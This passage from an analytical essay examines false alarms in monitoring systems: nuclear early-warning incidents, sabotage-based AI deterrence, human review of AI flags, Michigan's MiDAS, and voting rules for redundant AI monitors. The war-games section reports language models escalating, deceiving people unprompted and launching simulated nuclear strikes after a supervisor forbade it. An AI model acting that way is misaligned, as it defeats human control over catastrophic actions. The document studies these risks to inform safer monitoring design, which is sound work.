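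A false alarm can also cause operators to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but they were less sure that the controllers would have coped if a real attack had begun during the search for the source of the stray data.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported the launch of one US missile, then four more. Relations with the United States were very tense, and the Soviet Union had begun to rely on the satellites only that year.

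Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause from the satellite's position. The satellite, a US missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to look like missile exhaust. This is an expert reconstruction, not an official finding. A year later, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle, which fits this explanation.

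Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He expected any US attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and according to Physics Today, the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The satellites were meant to give leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, and the radars only about 15, so waiting for radar confirmation would have used up about half of that warning time.

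Popular accounts that credit Petrov alone with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role. He could not order a launch, other officers had procedures for checking an alarm, and the Soviet leadership might have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. But his reasoning depended on the satellite's particular mistake, and it would not have helped him if his screen had shown 200 missiles, as NORAD's did in 1979.

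### The arithmetic of repeated alarms

People stopped all three false alarms. To see how long such a record might last, let λ be the number of serious false alarms a year, q the chance that one of them leads to war, and T the number of years. The expected number of wars is λqT. If the alarms are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance of at least one war is:

P = 1 − exp(−λqT)

If there are five serious false alarms a year and each has a one in a thousand chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars over a century is 0.5, and the probability of at least one is about 39 per cent. A safeguard that prevents war in 999 of every 1,000 false alarms would therefore still leave a large risk over the century's 500 alarms.

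Suppose AI then cut the number of false alarms tenfold.

| Serious false alarms a year (λ) | Chance that each leads to war (q) | Chance of war in 100 years (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 63% |

If nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. But if the AI also led people to decide faster, and q rose tenfold as a result, the benefit would disappear. If q rose twentyfold, the better detector would make war more likely.

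One reason to expect q to rise is that people would be right to take a better system's alarms more seriously. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and the system always detected it, one alarm in 5,001 would be real with five false alarms a year, compared with one in 501 with a false alarm every two years. Leaders who became ten times as willing to fire would be responding sensibly to better evidence, but they would fire on false alarms as often as before.

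The time available also affects q. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the time officers need to identify a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes and leaders must decide after w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved is exp(−w/y). The paper's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. At that value, about 4 per cent of false alarms would be unresolved if leaders had 11 minutes to decide, and 42 per cent if they had 3 minutes.

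By the same formula, if AI software cut the average checking time to one minute, only 5 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved when leaders had 3 minutes to decide, and about one in 60,000 if they kept all 11 minutes. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some false alarms will be hard for any software to resolve. The benefit also depends heavily on whether a government uses the time saved for more checking or for a quicker launch.

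### Published estimates of the risk

The figures of five alarms a year and one chance in a thousand are illustrative, and neither is easy to measure. Even the historical count is uncertain. GAO lists the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says officers kept it below that level. If λ included all 78 display conferences of 1979, q would have to be far smaller, because officers dismissed nearly all of them immediately.

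Barrett and colleagues used the US record for 1977 to 1983, when each year had between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Their model followed each false alarm through the stages that would have to go wrong before a launch, and they ran it 10,000 times with different assumptions. The estimated chance of a US or Russian launch in response to a false warning averaged 2 per cent a year, with a median of 0.9 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. The illustrative figures give about 0.5 per cent a year, which is between the two medians.

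The range matters more than the averages. Barrett and colleagues' 90 per cent interval for the yearly risk of war in the main case runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of war over a century would be about 2 per cent at the lower figure and almost 100 per cent at the upper.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the last step, the decision to launch. No US leader is known to have faced that choice, and Barrett and colleagues count one case in Russia, when the warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible US missile in 1995. The leaders did not fire. From this single case, the model estimates an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch on a false warning in calm times. There were no cases during a crisis, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. These estimates reflect how little is known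 about how leaders behave and probably overstate the danger at this step, but the model also leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also found that reducing false alarms lowered the estimated risk less than proportionally. The main cause is statistical. When officers have stopped fewer false alarms in the past, there is less evidence that they will stop the next one. The finding therefore doesn't confirm that better detectors make people reckless.

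### Crises and chain reactions

The simple formula assumes that alarms are independent and that q is constant, but a crisis undermines both assumptions. In an *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper, Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. If any two indicated an attack, NORAD would have high confidence that one was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false signal from one type of sensor could be enough. NORAD might even have treated a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have disabled it.

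An AI monitor that used Bayes' rule would behave similarly, because political tension does make an attack more likely. Its designers would need to make sure it did not count the same tension twice, for example as a reason to expect an attack and again as a reason to trust a doubtful signal.

One country can also mistake another's precautions for preparations to attack. In 1980 journalists asked US officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation.

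If two automated systems each raised their alert level whenever they detected a rise in the other's, a fault in either could bring both to the highest level before any official had read the first message. Designers could break this loop by requiring a person to approve every rise above a certain level, or by making each system discount any activity on the other side that began just after its own side's alert.

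### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States might also use force against the computers that train AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain dominance over all others with a vastly superior AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

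Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. If a state lost control of such an AI or used it successfully, its rivals' survival would be at risk, so they would not wait for either to happen. Large data centres are also hard to protect. Burying one deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

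"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary.

The scheme depends on monitoring, because a state has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. Suppose a monitor wrongly reported that an ordinary data centre, built to run chatbots, was training a forbidden AI. Requesting an inspection in response would do little harm, but a missile strike might start a war. The risk from covert sabotage lies between these, and sabotage could cause a second false alarm on the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would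 help hide sabotage. For the same reason, a laboratory could mistake an ordinary bug for an attack, and a government that expected sabotage might then retaliate.

The formula for nuclear alarms applies here too. If states watched 200 large data centres, all of them harmless, and wrongly reported 1 per cent each year, there would be two false reports a year. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of a war within 20 years would be 33 per cent. These figures are invented, and an agreed inspection before any sabotage could make the chance that a false report leads to war much smaller. But fear would increase it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI took over AI research, it might compress a decade of progress into a year, in which case a state that once had ten months to investigate a suspicious project might have only one month.

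Critics doubt that this form of deterrence would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side would need to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. A secret cluster of chips, or a training run divided among several companies, would make those projects harder to see. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe that their project may be sabotaged, and there may always be some who don't. It also raises the possibility that a standoff lasting several years would make advanced AI more likely to end up with the wrong goals.

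In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues already address some of this. They agree that each side's willingness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and want states to agree on what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. They recommend building data centres far from cities. They also recommend using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that states need not rely on espionage. AI inspectors might check a project's code on site and report only whether it complied. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that "rumors alone" could make a state fear that a rival was preparing a dangerous project.

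These measures would reduce the danger of a false report, but most require rivals to cooperate before the crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues say the deterrent needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, yet an agreed escalation ladder and a system of inspections would be much like a treaty. Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, because sabotage that looks like a bug causes little diplomatic trouble but gives the victim no warning to stop.

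*Against racing to AGI* concedes that an unrestrained race for advanced AI would also increase the risk of war. The risk from deterrence should therefore be compared with the risk from a race, though nobody has good estimates of either. Inspections are well justified in both cases, but there is little justification for acting on an unconfirmed report, even if deterrence is sound in principle.

### Language models in war games

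A government that used AI to detect threats might also ask it how to respond. Researchers have tested how language models behave in that position by having them play national leaders. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes two such studies.

In the earlier study, five models, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-Chat, took part in simulations that involved cyberattacks and invasions. All five escalated the conflicts to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally resorted to violent or nuclear attacks. The later study put a dozen newer models through similar exercises, among them o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5. They took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes after a supervisor had ordered them not to. Models with stronger reasoning abilities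 did no better.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, so the results cannot show how often a current model would escalate. A simulated leader also has nothing to lose, and a model may treat the exercise as a story in which something dramatic should happen. The finding that models disobeyed is more useful to anyone designing a monitor, because it is one more reason to keep a model disconnected from weapons rather than rely on ordering it not to fire.

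The three historical alarms would make a good test for newer models. Researchers could give a model the displays from 1979, 1980 and 1983, along with the radar data that showed no missiles, and see whether it recommended waiting. They could then shorten the deadline or add a political crisis to see how quickly its advice changed. They would also need to include cases in which the attack is real, since a model that always recommended waiting would pass every test built from false alarms.

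### The position on AI in nuclear warning and command

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who decides alone, but sees only an AI's summary of the evidence and has five minutes to read it, would still satisfy that statement. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) list early warning among the common proposals for military AI. They think combining AI with nuclear weapons is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are.

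International rules have advanced little since then. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). New START, which limited the strategic warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February. Help Net Security reports that the US Department of Defense has a strategy for using AI to organise information for commanders, and that one part of this work involves nuclear command and communications.

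Verifying a ban would be difficult. Inspectors once used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Software gives off no such signal, and inspectors could not tell from outside whether a command system contained an AI or what the AI would do in a crisis.

Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, among other conditions, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy about giving so few people so much power in such an automated system. But such a system could also make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who are sure that their forces can retaliate after their own deaths have less reason to fire on a doubtful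 warning. This is true only if the system waits for evidence that is much harder to fake than a signal on a warning screen.

### Delay and recall

The most direct way to lower q is to give people more time. Barrett and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give each side more warning of an attack. They also modelled Pavel Podvig's proposal that each country lower its alert level half the time, without telling the other when.

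| Measure | Median yearly risk | Median if leaders believe false warnings only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The absolute figures are as uncertain as the rest of the model, but comparing them is informative. Extra minutes reduce the risk substantially, even if only one country acts and the sensors do not improve.

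In 2015 a group of US and Russian generals recommended going further and giving up launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before enemy missiles arrive. Common Dreams (2015) quotes their argument that deterrence would survive because both countries have forces designed to withstand a first strike and retaliate. The usual objection is that a first strike could destroy a country's leaders and communications along with many of its missiles. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The objection is strongest for a country with few submarines or a vulnerable chain of command.

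Delay can be dangerous in other kinds of monitoring too. If somebody were about to release a pathogen, waiting an hour for a second opinion could be fatal. A monitoring system can reduce this danger by starting, as the bomber crews did, with steps that people can undo. While people investigated, it could pause a training run and save its progress, or hold an order for synthetic DNA, which would delay the customer by a day if the alarm were false.

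Reversible steps still carry risk, because a rival may see an aircraft taking off and not know that it can turn back. They can also continue after the alarm has been called off, as when the Pacific command post took off after the all-clear. Each step should therefore end after a set time unless somebody renews it. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who decide whether an attack is happening from the people responsible for the response. That separation would suit any monitoring system.

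### Hotlines and shared warning centres

A call to the other side can sometimes settle an alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a hotline in 1979, updated under a protocol that took effect in March 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The same page describes an alarm that may have left little time for a call. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off the Oregon coast. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, later wondered how he should have used "the remaining four or five minutes".

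Talking was difficult even when there was no hurry. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message that called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". US officials argued over the reply for almost three weeks, then sent one that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser who thought the Soviet concern was reasonable, considered the reply gratuitously insulting.

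A denial made over a hotline is weak evidence on its own, because a government that had launched an attack would also have reason to call it a false alarm. The denial becomes stronger evidence if the caller can offer something to check, such as live data from the supposed launch site.

Shared warning centres are meant to provide that evidence routinely. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open one in Moscow, where officers from both countries would have exchanged data on missile launches, but it never opened. Officers there could have identified a scientific rocket or a test launch within minutes. The centre would have helped less with the 1980 chip failure, because the fault was in American communications and the Soviet officers could only have reported that their country had launched no missiles.

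A shared centre for AI projects would face the dilemma that Daley describes for verification, since the data that could clear a laboratory of suspicion might also reveal its secrets. The centre could start with less sensitive information, such as advance notice of large training runs and planned power cuts. A government that saw a rival's data centre suddenly shut down could then check whether the shutdown was planned before concluding that somebody had attacked it.

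## Human review: when people catch the machine's errors and when they do not

Officers dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 mainly because they could check them against satellite and radar data that showed no attack. Many plans for global monitoring rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes in the same way. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, the freedom officer has this job.

To clear the home brewer, the officer needs information the AI did not use, such as the brewer's answer to a question, because someone who studies the same picture as the AI may well make the same mistake. The officer also needs time to ask, enough biology to judge the answer, and the authority to close the case. Finally, officers must be able to disagree with the machine without being punished. If clearing one plotter would end an officer's career, but nobody counts wrongful arrests, the officer's safest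 choice is to send the police every time.

### Seven hundred million flags a year

The system in the Bayes calculation raised about eight million flags a year. A system that judges everyone every hour could raise far more, even if each judgement were very accurate. Judging eight billion people 8,760 times a year makes about 70 trillion judgements. If one in 100,000 is a false flag, there are about 700 million false flags a year. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 117 million hours, or the work of some 65,000 people at 1,800 hours a year each.

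The system would need about one reviewer for every 120,000 people, which the world could easily afford. Keeping the reviewers alert would be much harder. If the system flags each of 8,000 real plotters once, about one flag in 88,000 is genuine. A reviewer who handles 10,800 flags a year would see a genuine one about once every eight years.

Reviewers would have less work if the system combined repeated flags. The same yeast might set off the software every evening, and if the average innocent suspect received ten flags a year, treating them as one case would cut the workforce to about 6,500. But ten minutes is only enough to look at a screen and perhaps ask a question. If one flag in a hundred needed a four-hour visit, the visits would occupy another 15,600 people.

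### Searching for something that is almost never there

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that an image contained none. They almost never reported a tool that was not there, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.03 per cent.

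If the 65,000 reviewers performed equally well, they would confirm about 210,000 of the 700 million false flags, along with 5,600 real plotters. One confirmed flag in 39 would then be genuine, compared with one flag in 88,000 before review. This would spare almost all the innocent people who were flagged, but the reviewers would also clear 2,400 real plotters whom the AI had found. Even with perfect software, the whole system could catch at most 70 per cent of plotters, which is far too few if a single one could kill billions.

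Real reviewers might do worse, because their targets would be much rarer than one in a hundred and harder to recognise than a tool. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of about 200 million searches in a phone game where players inspect simulated luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites high miss rates among professionals too, up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

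Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Some misses may also be accidental button presses. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people can get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too soon. A button for reopening the last case would be a simple precaution against that, but it would not help a reviewer whose attention had drifted.

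### Automation bias

Reviewers can also accept a machine's judgement without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

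In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for the moderately familiar, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence of beginners. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

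Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, since a reviewer who has made a mistake should switch when given good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

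Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and had been much better at the task during practice (although the 8 and 18 per cent figures adjust for that). Although the cadets were more sceptical of bad advice, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

In a monitoring system, a reviewer who rejects correct advice could release a plotter. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

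Better software will not necessarily make reviewers more careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors from automation bias, or relying too heavily on a system, when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers have little reason to check a system that has been right for a long time.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to identify people suspected of benefit fraud, decide whether they were guilty and collect the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how the system worked. One contractor had recommended automation partly because agency staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

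MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would treat her as having earned $500 every week and flag her for hiding eight weeks of work.

It then sent her a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the system determined that she had committed fraud. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money" as her reason for claiming, even if she had denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

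Many people did not know they had been accused. The emails told them to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud, and the system kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned. One woman told the agency she had moved to a homeless shelter. The agency sent its finding of fraud to the shelter but never sent the questionnaire again.

After a lawsuit, Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed against. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. An often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier stage of the review,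 which covered 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

The lower reversal rate suggests that the investigators helped, but the investigators may also have received different kinds of cases. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and such findings were probably more common among the cases the computer decided alone. A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing, because most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, though without intending to commit fraud.

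The investigators' own error rate was still very high, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) shows why. It covers the first 14,454 of their cases to be reviewed. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff could also use the same decision trees as the software to decide cases. An investigator who applied the machine's rules to the machine's estimate of a claimant's wages had no independent way to tell that the estimate was wrong.

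The agency stopped the automatic judgements in August 2015, after 22 months. It finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017 and said that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of a separate lawsuit over the harm done, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that a 2019 ruling had limited the settlement to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

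The state also profited from the accusations. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a fund for fraud penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. When a body benefits from false alarms, someone outside it should also check for them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

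Governments often promise human oversight when they adopt a controversial algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Others let officials override the algorithm. The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight, which also requires officials to understand the algorithm and weigh other evidence.

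Green argues that all of these policies assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research shows they are bad at it. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and some studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

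Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Promising human review lets the agency keep the algorithm and blame a junior official when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get approval through a public, democratic process.

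Michigan's experience supports much of this. Investigators took part in more than a third of the unappealed cases and still left thousands of false accusations standing. When the scandal broke, the agency said that trained staff would now decide every case and would contact the claimant or the employer if they needed more information. That could be a real improvement, but the agency's statement gave no evidence of how accurate the staff were.

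One reply to Green is that his evidence shows that review often fails, not that it has to fail. He cites an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child-welfare algorithm in which staff overrode many errors. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians, and the officers who checked the missile warnings had separate sensors to consult. Green could accept all of this, since he asks agencies to prove that their form of review works and does not want machines to decide alone.

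A stronger objection is that Green's remedy would be hard to apply to a global monitor. There are too few real plots to show in advance that reviewers, like the software, can recognise them. Publishing the types of plot that reviewers tend to miss would also help plotters. An independent body could examine the evidence in secret, but the public would then have to trust that body. Still, his rule would at least prevent the use of a system whose reviewers fail even on test cases.

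### Judging before seeing the verdict

Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the AI's estimate. This should make them less likely to copy it, but the aircraft experiments cannot show how much it helps, because every participant judged first. Some still switched from their own answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The system could therefore send disagreements to a second reviewer instead of asking the first to reconsider.

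Even if reviewers couldn't see the AI's estimate, they would still know that it had flagged the case. To hide that too, the system could mix in cases that the AI had cleared. Reviewers might then occasionally find a plotter the AI had missed. Adding an equal number of cleared cases would double the workforce to 130,000.

### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries test their screeners by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether such tests also make people better at finding real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one real image in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 test images to 250 real ones and gave the correct answer after each test.

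The improvement was narrow. In a second experiment people looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had been tested on most, but did not inspect more of the image. Reviewers who practised on planted pictures of anthrax cultures might therefore get better at spotting anthrax cultures without improving much at spotting anything else.

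Even so, planted cases have done better than most alternatives. Becker and colleagues list several that did not solve the problem, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, although Becker and colleagues found no such increase. Having two people check each image has produced mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases caught no more targets than having two people check each image.

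Planting about seven million cases a year in the global system would raise the share of flags that looked genuine to one in a hundred. This would add only 1 per cent to the work, which would take roughly 650 more reviewers. Each reviewer would see about a hundred planted cases a year. The system would have to keep these cases from reaching the police, or risk repeating NORAD's 1979 mistake with test data.

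### Reasons and appeals

Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong recommendations more, or did nothing to help them use its predictions. Current language models could make this worse because they can write a fluent argument for almost any verdict. Requiring reviewers to write down what evidence, apart from the AI's estimate, supports their decision would probably be more useful than giving them an explanation.

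The accused person needs reasons even more. MiDAS's notices told people they had misled the agency but not why the agency thought they had done so on purpose, which made the charge very hard to answer. The woman with five weeks of wages could have cleared herself with a few payslips if the notice had said which weeks were in question.

Appeals help people who know about them and can use them. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the unemployment agency's decisions that came before them, often because new facts came out at the hearing. But of roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, only 4,955, or 7 per cent, were resolved on appeal. The notices gave people 30 days to appeal and did not mention that they could appeal later for a good reason. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed.

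The authorities running a monitoring system could avoid part of this problem by reviewing every serious penalty, even without an appeal, and never treating silence as guilt. They could also postpone the penalty until any appeal was over, unless they believed that somebody was about to release a pathogen. In such an emergency, they could detain the person briefly and guarantee a hearing within days. Secret surveillance makes appeals much harder, because people cannot challenge a flag they don't know about. Appeals also don't correct missed threats, because a plotter won't report that the system overlooked him.

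### Measuring the reviewers

Some of the guidance that Green examined treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. But how often a reviewer disagrees is a poor measure of skill. When only one flag in 88,000 is genuine, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right 99.999 per cent of the time and would miss every plotter.

A fair test would plant two kinds of cases, realistic plots and innocent people who look suspicious, and count the mistakes on each separately. Reviewers whose results fell could take a break or more training, as airport screeners do when they fall below a monthly standard. The results should go to someone outside the body that runs the monitor, who should have the power to suspend arrests if reviewers in general fell below the standard. Otherwise the body could respond to bad results by making the test easier.

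## Redundancy: why several monitors may fail together

Engineers often guard against a faulty part by adding a spare. An airliner can fly on one engine if the other stops, and a monitoring system could have a second AI judge each case, since the first may be wrong. How much the second AI helps depends on the rule for combining the two judgements and, even more, on whether both AIs make the same mistakes.

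### Voting rules

Two monitors each miss a share m of real threats and wrongly flag a share f of innocent people. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one monitor on a case makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If the system acts only when both raise a flag:

False alarms = f²

Misses = 1 − (1 − m)² = 2m − m²

If it acts when either monitor raises a flag, the pattern reverses:

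False alarms = 2f − f²

Misses = m²

With n monitors, the system could act when at least k of them raise a flag. If each has a probability p of flagging a particular kind of case, then:

P(at least k of n flag it) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n. The value of p is f for an innocent person and 1 − m for a plotter.

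The hypothetical global system in the Bayes calculation missed 1 per cent of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else. With identical but independent monitors, the yearly results would be:

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 8 million | 80 |
| Both of two | 8,000 | 159 |
| Either of two | 16 million | 0.8 |
| Any two of three | 24,000 | 2.4 |
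| All three | 8 | 238 |

Requiring two monitors to agree would make about half of all flags correct, compared with one in a thousand for a single monitor. Requiring any two of three to agree would produce far fewer false alarms and missed events than relying on one. These gains would ease the base-rate problem, but they depend almost entirely on the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent.

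The best voting rule also depends on which mistake is worse. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions were right. Setting the number of votes required according to how bad each kind of mistake is, instead of always following the majority, reduced the expected loss by about 13 per cent. Also allowing for the models' shared errors brought the reduction to nearly 16 per cent.

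A flag from either monitor might therefore be enough to justify asking the home brewer a question, while an arrest would require flags from both. Opponents will adapt to whichever rule applies. When both monitors must agree, a plotter can escape by deceiving only one of them, and when one flag is enough, somebody can frame an innocent laboratory the same way.

### Common-cause failure

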